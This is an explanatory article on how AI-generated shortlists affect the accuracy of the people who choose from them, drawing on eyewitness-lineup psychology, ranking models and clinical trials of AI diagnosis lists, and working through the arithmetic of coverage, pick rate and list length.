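# How AI-generated shortlists affect the accuracy of the people who choose from them

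## What an AI shortlist is and how its final choice is scored

An AI shortlist is a small set of candidates that an AI system selects from a larger pool and shows to a person, who then picks one or rejects them all. Programmers choose from such lists when an AI offers several pieces of code, and police examiners do so when a face recognition system returns possible matches for a photograph. The result depends on both the AI, which has to put the right answer on the list, and the person, who has to find it there.

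Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can request up to four solutions to the same task, according to *Codex CLI features*, the manual for its command-line version. OpenAI announced the feature as a way to explore possible solutions and pick the best one, in a post reproduced in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Suppose a reviewer asks for four patches (proposed changes to a program) to fix a bug, reads them, and either merges one or sends all four back. The reviewer is the final chooser. The pool size, n, is the number of candidates the AI had, and the list size, k, is the number it shows. Here both are four, because the reviewer sees every patch. If a system writes sixteen patches and shows the four it ranks highest, then n = 16 and k = 4, and its ranking may discard the only working patch before anyone reads it.

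### Coverage and pick rate

Coverage is the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. The pick rate is the share of cases in which the person picks the right answer, given that it is on the list. If a case counts as a success only when the person ends up with the right answer, then

accuracy = coverage × pick rate.

Suppose an AI produces a shortlist of patches for each of 100 bug reports, and 80 of the lists include a working patch. If the reviewer picks a working patch from 60 of those 80 lists, coverage is 0.80, the pick rate is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60. Accuracy equals coverage times the pick rate by the definition of conditional probability, so this holds for any chooser, human or not.

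Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) derive it in *TRACE* for search agents, AI programs that answer a question by looking things up over many steps. They had agents attempt each question up to sixteen times and trained a second program to select one of the finished attempts. The table gives their averages over three sets of hard research questions and two agents. The last column is accuracy divided by coverage.

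| Attempts per question | Coverage | Accuracy | Pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 89% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 75.3% | 87% |
| 16 | 90.9% | 78.6% | 86% |

Accuracy rose even though the pick rate fell at every step, because coverage grew faster than the pick rate shrank. Reporting either factor alone would therefore be misleading. An engineer who saw only the pick rate would conclude that adding candidates made the results worse, and one who saw only coverage would believe that the system had solved 91% of the questions.

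Coverage is easier to improve than selection because it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, that is 59% for four attempts and 97% for sixteen. More attempts don't always improve selection. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that produces the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and another 30% of the time. With enough attempts, a majority vote will almost certainly return the most common wrong answer, even though the right one is almost certainly in the pool. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a measured case from logs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on school mathematics problems. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage reached 1.00, while the accuracy of choosing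 the most common answer leveled off at 0.87. The newer agents in the table still show a 12-point gap between coverage and selection accuracy at sixteen attempts.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a measure called oracle-gap recovery to find out whether the chooser or the pool of candidates is limiting a system. It is the actual chooser's improvement over a single attempt, divided by the improvement a perfect chooser would achieve with the same candidates. For the sixteen-attempt row above, it is (78.6 − 59.7) ÷ (90.9 − 59.7), or about 61%. Low recovery suggests that the chooser is the bottleneck, and high recovery suggests that the pool is. The choosers in all of these studies are programs, so the same calculation can be applied to people, but the results may differ.

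### Possible outcomes of one choice

The identity counts every list that lacks the right answer as a wrong final choice. A person who is allowed to reject the whole list can still respond correctly to such a list, so a fuller scoring needs to treat lists that contain the answer separately from those that don't.

| | Picks the right candidate | Picks a wrong candidate | Rejects the list |
|---|---|---|---|
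| Answer-present list | Right pick | Wrong pick | Missed answer |
| Answer-absent list | Impossible | Wrong pick | Correct rejection |

A missed answer sends the reviewer back for another round of patches, whereas a wrong pick puts a faulty patch into the program. If correct rejections count as successes, the score becomes coverage × pick rate + (1 − coverage) × correct-rejection rate. In the example of 100 bug reports, a reviewer who rejects half of the 20 lists with no correct patch scores 0.70 instead of 0.60. Both scores are valid, but if an organization reports only "accuracy", a reader can't tell which one it used.

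### The police lineup as an experiment on choosing

Psychologists have studied choices like this for decades in experiments on police lineups. In a lineup, the police show a witness one suspect and several fillers, who are people they know to be innocent. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, report that police in the United States most often use five fillers and police in the United Kingdom eight, while German recommendations call for at least seven. A lineup is culprit-present if the suspect is the culprit and culprit-absent if not, and the police do not know which kind they have. The witness can identify the suspect, identify a filler or reject the lineup.

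In laboratory studies, the experimenter knows whether the culprit is in the lineup. Participants watch a film of a staged crime and then see a lineup that contains either the culprit or an innocent suspect in his place. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, showed 1,565 adults a film of about 130 seconds in which four soccer hooligans attack a rival fan. Each participant then saw four lineups of six photographs, two with a culprit and two without. The researchers had filmed the scene twice with different actors, so the same face was a culprit for some participants and an innocent suspect for others. When the culprit was present, participants identified him in 40% of lineups, chose a filler in 31% and rejected the rest. When he was absent, they rejected 46% of lineups and wrongly picked someone in the other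 54%.

Such experiments are useful for thinking about AI shortlists because the experimenter knows the correct answer, participants can answer "none of these", and the experimenter can vary the number of candidates, their similarity or the instructions while holding the rest constant. But they differ from AI shortlists in several ways, so any conclusions about AI drawn from them are inferences.

A witness compares each face with a memory they cannot check, whereas a code reviewer can run a patch and a face examiner can compare two photographs side by side. A lineup also tests only whether one particular suspect is the culprit. The other faces are fillers, included to make the test fair, so the police know at once that a witness who picks one is wrong. On an AI shortlist, any candidate could be correct, several may be, and nobody has marked the wrong ones in advance. AI systems also often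 rank candidates by score, while the police do not show the witness a ranking. The lineup literature is therefore a better guide to how people choose from a list than to how often a code reviewer will be right.

### Discriminability and willingness to choose

Lineup researchers usually summarize performance with a hit rate and a false alarm rate. In *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, Wixted and Mickes (2018) give an example in which witnesses to culprit-present lineups identify the culprit 70% of the time, a filler 20% of the time and nobody 10% of the time, so the hit rate is 0.70. In culprit-absent lineups, the witnesses identify the innocent suspect 6% of the time and a filler 30% of the time, and reject the lineup the remaining 64%. Wixted and Mickes put the false alarm rate at 0.06 rather than 0.36 because picking a filler can't lead to a conviction. That reasoning doesn't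 apply to an AI shortlist. A reviewer who merges a faulty patch makes the same mistake whichever faulty patch it is, so the comparable false alarm rate counts every wrong pick and would be 0.36.

A chooser may have a high hit rate because they are good at telling right candidates from wrong ones (discriminability) or because they are ready to pick something (willingness to choose). Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose reviewers judge one patch at a time and form an overall impression of its quality. Impressions vary in a bell curve, and the average for working patches is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for faulty ones. That distance, written d′, is the discriminability. Each reviewer accepts a patch if the impression exceeds a personal threshold, given in the table as standard deviations above the average for faulty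 patches.

| Reviewer | Threshold | Accepts working patches | Accepts faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Middling | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| Strict | 1.5 | 50% | 7% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling the right candidate from the wrong ones, and differ only in how willing they are to choose. For many years lineup researchers compared procedures by dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate. That ratio would be misleading here because it is about 2.7 for the lenient reviewer, 4.4 for the middling one and 7.5 for the strict one.

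Researchers can address this problem by comparing whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at successive levels of willingness to choose, which researchers usually infer from people's stated confidence. The three reviewers would be three points on one curve. A procedure that improves discriminability produces a higher curve, with more hits at any given false alarm rate, and the increase in the area under the curve measures the improvement.

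The simplest assumption about choosing from a list is that people pick the candidate that makes the strongest impression, if that impression exceeds a threshold. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, simulated this rule for one, two, three and six photographs. Hit rates and false alarm rates both fell as photographs were added, although memory and threshold stayed the same. With more fillers, there is a greater chance that one of them looks more familiar than the culprit. The areas under the curves for one and six photographs, measured over the same range of false alarm rates, typically differed only in the fourth decimal place. A drop in correct choices on a longer list therefore does not prove that people have become worse judges.

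ROC analysis has a drawback that matters more for AI lists than for the courts. Lineup researchers merge filler picks with rejections to fit three responses into two categories. *Delays reduce culprit-presence detection but do not affect guessing-based selection* (2025) objects that this discards information, since rejecting a culprit-absent lineup is correct and picking a filler from it is an error. Rotello and Chen defend the merger because the legal system cares about suspects. Their defense is sound for policing, but it doesn't justify merging wrong picks with rejections when any wrong pick does damage.

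### The two-high-threshold model

A group of psychologists in Düsseldorf has developed a model that uses all of the response categories. The two-high-threshold eyewitness identification model breaks each response down into a sequence of events, each with its own probability. When the culprit is present, the witness detects him with probability *dP* and picks him. If detection fails, the witness may still choose the suspect because he stands out from the fillers, as would the only color photograph among black-and-white ones. That happens with probability *b*. If it does not happen either, the witness guesses with probability *g*, and the guess is equally likely to fall on any of the k people in the lineup. A witness who does not guess rejects the lineup. Adding up the paths that end in the right pick gives

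P(right pick | present) = *dP* + (1 − *dP*)[*b* + (1 − *b*)*g*/k].

For culprit-absent lineups, the model has a separate probability, *dA*, that the witness notices that none of the people shown can be the culprit. If the witness doesn't notice this, standing out and guessing work as before, because a witness who has detected nothing cannot know which kind of lineup it is. The two detection probabilities are the two thresholds in the model's name.

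If *dP* = 0.4, *b* = 0 and *g* = 0.6, the chance of a right pick is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6/3 = 0.52 with three candidates and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6/6 = 0.46 with six. The person detects the right answer equally often in both cases, so the six-point drop comes entirely from guesses being less likely to be right. Wrong picks rise from 24% to 30%, and missed answers stay at 24%. Holding *dP* and *g* fixed is a simplification, because Menne and colleagues found that both change with lineup size.

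Bell and colleagues estimated *dP* at 0.30, *g* at about 0.55, and *b* and *dA* at 0.06 each. With k = 6, the formula gives 0.40, which matches the 40% of culprits that their participants identified. About a quarter of those correct picks therefore came from guessing or from the suspect standing out, rather than from recognition.

*Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* (Winter, Menne and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments that tested whether each parameter measures what it is named for. Each experiment changed one feature of the situation that should affect one parameter.

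| Parameter | What the researchers varied | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| *dP* | A film of about 130 seconds or of 13 seconds | 742 |
| *b* | Birthmarks on every face except the suspect's, or on none | 756 |
| *g* | An instruction that a culprit was likely, or unlikely, to be in the lineup | 754 |
| *dA* | Birthmarks on every face in culprit-absent lineups, or on none | 772 |

In all four experiments, the intended parameter moved in the expected direction. The experiment on instructions also clearly shows the effect of willingness to choose. Among participants who saw all six photographs at once, telling them that a culprit was likely to be present raised correct identifications from 32% to 38%. It also raised filler picks in culprit-present lineups from 20% to 34% and cut correct rejections of culprit-absent lineups from 63% to 44%. The difference in *dP*, 0.26 against 0.29, was not statistically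 significant. A designer who counted only correct identifications would have mistaken the effect of the instruction for an improvement.

Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, repeated the exercise on eight published data sets, two for each parameter, and again the intended parameters changed. The parameters are not perfectly separate, though. People guessed more when they had seen the culprit only briefly, apparently to make up for a poor memory. In one experiment with 8,925 participants, the estimate of *dP* was 0.22 for fair lineups and 0.32 for lineups in which the suspect stood out, although this difference between lineups should not affect detection.

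In its unrestricted form, the threshold model has as many free parameters as there are independent response categories, so a good fit to a single data set means little. The evidence for the model comes from experiments that change one parameter at a time and from restricted versions that could have failed to fit. Winter and colleagues could estimate the parameters only for groups, because each participant gave just four responses. The model also conflicts with signal detection theory. In the threshold model, a witness who detects the culprit picks him no matter how many fillers are in the lineup, whereas in signal detection theory each additional face has some chance of looking more familiar than the culprit. Winter and colleagues answer that every model of this kind simplifies and should be judged by its usefulness. That is reasonable, but the choice of model still affects what one should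 expect from a longer list.

### Adapting the formula to AI lists

In a lineup it is the suspect who may stand out, and in a culprit-present lineup the suspect is the culprit. The parameter *b* can therefore only add right picks when the answer is present. On an AI shortlist the candidate that stands out may be wrong: a patch with a long and confident explanation, say, or the one at the top of the ranking. A natural adaptation is to add a probability *q* that the candidate that stands out is the right one:

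P(right pick | present) = *dP* + (1 − *dP*)[*bq* + (1 − *b*)*g*/k].

The lineup experiments provide no estimate of *q*, and this version has no validation comparable to that of the original. With *dP* = 0.4, *g* = 0.6, k = 6 and *b* = 0.3, the pick rate is 62% if the conspicuous candidate is always right (*q* = 1), 44% if it is always wrong (*q* = 0), and 46% if nothing stands out. Conspicuousness helps whenever *q* exceeds *g*/k, which is 0.10 here. This low threshold offers limited reassurance, because on answer-absent lists whatever stands out is wrong by definition and draws people who would have rejected the list into wrong picks.

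If m of the k candidates are correct, the guessing term is m/k instead of 1/k, assuming people guess uniformly at random. For example, if two of four patches fix the bug, a guess succeeds with probability 2/4. People who see a ranking may not guess uniformly, in which case the term also depends on where the correct answers are on the list.

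## When a person choosing from the list beats the AI's first pick

An AI system that can produce a shortlist can also return only its top candidate. Showing the list takes the person's time and lets them choose wrongly. It improves accuracy only if the person's choice is right more often than the AI's first pick.

### The break-even rule

First-pick accuracy is the share of all cases in which the AI's top candidate is right. A person who chooses from the list is right in a share of cases equal to coverage × pick rate, so the list beats the first pick only if

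pick rate > first-pick accuracy ÷ coverage.

Suppose the AI's first pick is right in 70% of cases and its list contains the right answer in 90%. To beat the first pick, a person must choose the right answer from more than 77.8% (0.70 ÷ 0.90) of the lists that contain it. A person who does so for only 75% of those lists is right in 67.5% of all cases, and would be more accurate if they always accepted the first pick.

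Whenever the AI's first pick is right, the list contains the answer, so the ratio is also how often the top candidate is right when the list contains the answer. To beat the AI's first pick, a person has to choose correctly more often than someone who always takes the top candidate.

It helps to split the pick rate into two habits. Let *a* be first-pick accuracy and *c* coverage. Let *s* be how often the person keeps a first pick that is right, and *r* how often they find the right answer when it stands further down the list. The list wins if

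(*c* − *a*) × *r* > *a* × (1 − *s*).

The left side counts the right answers a person rescues from further down the list, and the right side counts the right first picks they abandon. In the example, the right answer is at the top in 70 of every 100 cases and further down in 20. A person who abandons one in ten of the right first picks loses 7 answers, so they must rescue more than 7 of the 20 to beat the AI. This gets harder as the AI's first picks improve. If first-pick accuracy rises to 85% while coverage stays at 90%, only 5 cases in 100 are left to rescue, and anyone who abandons more than about 6% of the right first picks will be less accurate than the AI even if they rescue all 5.

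The rule changes if the person can give an answer that is not on the list, as doctors usually can. If the person supplies the right answer in 30% of the cases where the list lacks it, accuracy in the example rises by 3 percentage points and the required pick rate falls from 77.8% to 74.4%.

Designers usually hope for a joint gain, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. For that, people choosing from the list have to be more accurate than the AI's first pick and also more accurate than they are without the AI.

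### A model with two noisy rankings

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, work out when a joint gain is possible. In their model, the goal is to pick the best of n items. The AI ranks the items imperfectly and shows the person its top k. The person, whose own ranking is also imperfect, must choose from those k and picks the one they rank highest.

Both rankings come from the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy orderings. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × number of inversions), where an inversion is a pair of items in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. At φ = 0 every ranking is equally likely, and as φ grows, the correct ranking becomes nearly certain.

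Donahue and colleagues call it a "good event" when the AI's first pick is wrong but the person chooses the best item from the list, and a "bad event" when the AI ranks the best item first but the person chooses something else. A person choosing from the list is more likely to get the best item than the AI's first pick is to be the best item exactly when good events are more probable in total than bad ones.

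For any list shorter than n, there are equally many good and bad events. Swapping the best item with the AI's first pick, in both the AI's ranking and the person's, turns each good event into a different bad one. If all rankings were equally likely, a list would therefore provide no benefit. A list can help only if good events are more likely than the bad events paired with them.

The two main theorems concern opposite assumptions about how the person forms a ranking:

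- If the two rankings are independent, the person and the AI are equally accurate, and the AI shows exactly two of three or more items, the pair always finds the best item more often than either party alone.
- If the person is fully anchored, meaning that they take the AI's ranking as the truth and scatter their own noise around it, the pair always does worse than the AI alone. This holds for every list of at least two items and fewer than n, however accurate either party is.

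### A worked case with three items

Take three items, A, B and C, in order from best to worst, and let the AI show two of them. Suppose each inversion halves a ranking's probability, which corresponds to φ = 0.69. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities, for the AI and the person alike:

| Ranking | Inversions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 |
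| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 |

Either party alone finds A when its ranking starts with A, which has probability 8/21 + 4/21 = 12/21, or 57.1%.

The AI drops whichever item it ranks last. It shows A and B with probability 12/21, A and C with probability 6/21, and B and C with probability 3/21. Coverage is therefore 18/21, or 85.7%.

Faced with A and B, the person picks A if A comes before B in their own ranking. Three of the rankings satisfy this, with a total probability of 14/21. Faced with A and C, the person picks A with probability 16/21. The pair therefore finds the best item with probability

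12/21 × 14/21 + 6/21 × 16/21 = 264/441 = 59.9%.

The break-even pick rate is 57.1 ÷ 85.7 = 66.7%, and the person's actual pick rate is 59.9 ÷ 85.7 = 69.8%.

Good events have a total probability of 88/441 and bad events 76/441, which accounts for the gain of 2.7 points. There are six of each, and they form six pairs. In five pairs the two events are equally probable, so the whole gain comes from the sixth. In its good event, the AI ranks the items C, A, B and the person ranks them correctly, which has probability 16/441. In its bad event, the AI ranks them A, C, B and the person ranks them in reverse of the correct order, which has probability 4/441. The list helps here because the AI's error was to put the worst item first, and a person is unlikely to make the same error independently.

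The general proof for two-item lists follows the same pattern. The swap removes exactly one inversion from the AI's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. When the AI and the person are equally accurate, the second effect is at least as large as the first, so no bad event is more probable than its partner, and at least one is less probable.

Now suppose the person is fully anchored. Whatever the AI ranked first, the person keeps it with probability 14/21 and switches to the second item with probability 7/21. The AI ranks A first with probability 12/21 and second with probability 6/21, so the pair finds A with probability

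12/21 × 14/21 + 6/21 × 7/21 = 210/441 = 47.6%.

A person who always chose the AI's first pick would be right 57.1% of the time, as often as the AI. The anchored person in the theorem does worse because they choose a different item a third of the time, without any information of their own to guide them.

Partial anchoring also lowers the pair's accuracy. Donahue and colleagues model it by counting inversions partly against the true order and partly against the AI's order. In the worked case, the pair's accuracy falls to 57.0% when the AI's order has a weight of one quarter, just below what either party achieves alone, and to 53.8% when the weight is one half. In their simulations with five items, the pair still did better than either party alone when the weight was small or the list was short. Under strong anchoring, the best list length could be one, which means letting the AI decide.

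### When one party is more accurate

People and AI systems are rarely equally good at a task. Suppose the person in the worked case, who is right 57.1% of the time alone, is paired with AIs of different accuracy. The formulas of Donahue and colleagues give a joint gain only if the AI's first pick is right between about 51% and 61% of the time. A weaker AI leaves the best item off the list too often, and a stronger one does better without the person. A perfect AI would always show A and B, but the person, who ignores the AI's order in this model, would still choose B a third of the time. The pair would therefore be right 66.7% of the time, compared with 100% for the AI alone.

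The band of AI accuracy extends further below the person's accuracy than above it. Donahue and colleagues prove for three items that the pair does better when the more accurate party makes the final choice. Once the party drawing up the shortlist almost always includes the best item, improving it further helps little, whereas any improvement in the final chooser helps directly. In their model, when the AI is clearly the better judge, the pair therefore does better if the person draws up the shortlist and the AI chooses from it, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

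These results do not depend entirely on the Mallows model. Donahue and colleagues also ran simulations in which the person and the AI each see every item's true value plus random noise and rank the items by what they see. With ten items and two shown, equally accurate partners again produced a joint gain, and the gain again held up better when the person was the more accurate partner than when the AI was.

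The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the person anchors on the AI's first pick or relies on the same information as the AI, the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the person and the AI value items differently

Donahue and colleagues assume that the person and the AI are trying to recover the same true ranking. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, let the AI aim at a different ranking from the person's. In their example, a driver choosing alone among three routes picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. If a navigation app shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks correctly, because the list omits the route she sometimes mistakes for the best.

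The effect also appears in the worked case. Suppose the AI's ranking without noise is A, C, B, while the person's is still A, B, C, and the amount of noise is unchanged. The AI's first-pick accuracy and coverage stay the same because A is still first in its ranking without noise. But A now appears more often beside C, which the person can reject more easily than B. The pick rate rises from 69.8% to 73.0%, and the pair's accuracy rises from 59.9% to 62.6%.

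Song and colleagues prove the general version for tasks where only the best item has value. The most helpful AI puts that item first and ranks the others in the reverse of the person's order. The least helpful AI puts the best item last and keeps the others in the person's order. In the worked example, this second AI cuts the pair's accuracy to 29.9%, far below what the person achieves alone.

If the second-best item is nearly as good as the best, however, the person loses something when a poor alternative takes its place on the list. A very inaccurate person is also hurt by disagreement over anything but the least valuable items, because they often pick the poor alternative. The result is therefore most relevant to tasks with one right answer and a chooser who can recognize it reasonably well.

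Song and colleagues also extend the guarantee about two-item lists. If the AI is as accurate as the person and agrees with them about the order of every item they value, a list of any length from two to n − 1 gives a better expected result than the person choosing alone. When only one item has value, the list also beats the AI's first pick, because that pick is exactly as accurate as the person's. The proof still assumes that the person sees an unordered set and doesn't favor the top position, which Song and colleagues concede is almost certainly untrue of real users.

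A single list that serves many people can also leave out some of their favorites. Song and colleagues simulated menus of three kinds of sushi out of five. They treated about 5,000 people's recorded rankings as their true tastes and added noise to their choices. Past a certain level of accuracy, the more reliably the simulated diners recognized their own favorites, the smaller the share of them that any fixed menu helped. Someone who already chooses well gains little from a shorter menu and loses a lot if it omits their favorite.

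### Trials with AI diagnosis lists

Medicine offers the most direct test of these ideas, because doctors routinely draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and AI systems can now produce one too. The theory suggests that if the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, they should do better with its list than alone, but still worse than the AI. Medicine fits the theoretical model only loosely, since doctors can see the AI's order and may write down a diagnosis that is not on its list.

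Harada, Katsukura and colleagues ran an early randomized trial with 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital (*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, 2021). Each doctor read 16 case histories, with two minutes for each, and wrote down up to three diagnoses per case. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them. Doctors who saw the list included the right diagnosis in their answers in 57.4% of cases, compared with 56.3% for doctors who didn't see it.

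That near-tie combines two differences in opposite directions. When the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, doctors who saw it were right 84% of the time, against 73% for those who did not. When the list lacked it, they were right 31% of the time, against 39%. With so few doctors, neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, the list would have helped whenever it contained the right diagnosis in more than a little over 40% of cases, so the overall result depends heavily on the researchers' choice of 50%. In 15% of all cases, doctors with the list wrote down only wrong diagnoses taken from it. Interns did this in 25% of cases and fully trained doctors in 9%. The trial does not report the accuracy of the AI's first pick, so it can only compare doctors who had the list with doctors who did not.

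In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a medical model that Google built on its older PaLM 2 language model, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty doctors listed up to ten diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and reference works alone or those plus AMIE. AMIE's interface suggested that doctors begin by asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, and they could then ask further questions.

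AMIE's own first diagnosis was right in 29.2% of cases, and its list of ten contained the right one in 59.1%. To match AMIE's first pick, a person choosing from the list would therefore have to pick the right diagnosis in 49.4% of the cases where it was listed, which is the break-even pick rate. Doctors using AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of all cases. Even if all of those diagnoses were on AMIE's list, the doctors' pick rate would have been only 42.6%. This estimate is rough, because the lists doctors saw in conversation may have differed from the one AMIE produced alone, but it is well below the break-even rate.

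AMIE made doctors' first diagnoses more accurate, but search helped almost as much. Their first diagnosis was right in 15.9% of cases unaided, 24.3% with search and 25.2% with AMIE. The difference was larger for their full lists, which contained the right diagnosis in 51.8% of cases with AMIE and 44.5% with search.

McDuff and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the assisted doctors and AMIE alone. Doctors tended to stick to the diagnoses they had written down before seeing the AI's, and the two-stage design may have strengthened this habit. Their follow-up questions sometimes led AMIE toward wrong conclusions. They also wanted the model's output to show when it was uncertain. The first explanation is the opposite of anchoring on the AI, because it attributes the lost accuracy to doctors passing over good suggestions rather than copying bad ones.

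Later trials with stronger models show the same ordering. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, on complex cases, with GPT-5 as the AI. It also summarizes the results of *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which tested two ways of combining clinicians with an AI. The table gives the results in percent. In the two McDuff rows, the doctors without AI had no reference works either.

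| Trial | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | First diagnosis right | 15.9 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| McDuff and colleagues | Right diagnosis among up to ten | 33.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 |
| Everett and colleagues | Score on the cases | 75 | 82 and 85 | 90 |
| *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* | Right diagnosis among three | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

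In every row, the assisted doctors did better than the unassisted ones and worse than the AI. The model of two rankings predicts this result when the AI is far more accurate than the person. But the result doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism, because any doctor who accepts some of a better adviser's suggestions and ignores others will also score between the two.

Doctors with AI help do not always do better than doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through cases with or without a language model. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had a median of 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

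None of these trials isolates the effect of showing a list. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list's first pick was right in 65% of cases and the list contained the right diagnosis in 80%, so the break-even pick rate was 81%. In all 16 cases where the right diagnosis was listed, it was first or second, so the last three candidates were never correct.

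Radiologists who saw the list scored 2.5 points higher than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). Those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group, but when they score the list, they usually count the AI as right if any of its five diagnoses is right. This measures the list's coverage, not the first-pick accuracy needed for the break-even rule.

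The figures on how often radiologists followed the AI give a better estimate of whether they beat its first pick. When the first diagnosis on the list was right, the radiologists chose it at most 88% of the time, so they lost about 8 of the AI's 65 percentage points of accuracy. To match the AI, they had to be right in at least 23% of the cases where its first diagnosis was wrong. They copied the wrong diagnosis in 63% of those cases when the AI's explanation was sound and in 80% when it was not. That left between 20% and 37% for all other answers, right or wrong, so a gain over the AI's first pick is unlikely. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis without reasoning followed it only 25% to 31% of the time.

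Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others. This is plausible, but the comparison between formats is flawed because GPT-4's first answer was right in 65% of cases when it produced a list, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 80% when it reasoned step by step. In an analysis limited to cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the list group scored 96% and the reasoning group 94%. But a regression that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favored the reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence that this list failed to help than that lists in general are harmful.

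One recent trial compared doctors who had an AI's list of diagnoses with the AI alone, but the result was too imprecise to show which did better. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, the doctor saw a list of possible diagnoses that changed as the conversation went on. The doctors' three submitted diagnoses included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the list and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was right in 57.0% with the list and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

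In the same trial, the list helped most on the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, and it lowered accuracy by 8 points on the easiest quarter. This fits the break-even logic, since a doctor who is nearly always right has little to gain from a list and can still be misled by it. But Cusacovich and colleagues measured each case's difficulty by how often the trial's own unassisted doctors got it wrong. Some cases will have looked hard or easy by luck, which exaggerates both the gain and the loss.

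Studies without a control group can make lists look better than they are. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Part of these gains may come from seeing each case a second time. In the trial by McDuff and colleagues, a second look with search engines alone raised the accuracy of doctors' top-ranked diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points.

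In everyday practice, clinicians sometimes choose a diagnosis other than the AI's first pick. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a review of the research, clinicians in 102,059 online primary care visits chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time, another diagnosis from its list 23.3% of the time, and one that was not on the list 15.8% of the time. These figures measure how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Without an independent diagnosis for each visit, we can't tell how often choosing a different diagnosis corrected the AI's mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

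## How many candidates to show

The simplest way to set the length of a shortlist is to show the same number of candidates in every case, however uncertain the AI is. Each added candidate raises coverage, but usually by less than the one before, because the AI lists its most likely candidates first. When the right answer is already on the list, an added candidate gives people another wrong option to choose, which can lower the pick rate. People are most accurate at the length where coverage × pick rate is highest.

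### A worked example

Suppose an AI's first candidate is right in 60% of cases and its coverage grows as in the table. A person shown only one candidate always accepts it, so the pick rate starts at 100%. It falls by 5 percentage points with each added candidate.

| List size (k) | Coverage | Pick rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 72% | 95% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 72.0% |
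| 4 | 86% | 85% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 72.0% |
| 6 | 93% | 75% | 69.8% |
| 7 | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 96% | 65% | 62.4% |

Four candidates give the best result. In general, one more candidate is worth showing only if

new coverage ÷ old coverage > old pick rate ÷ new pick rate.

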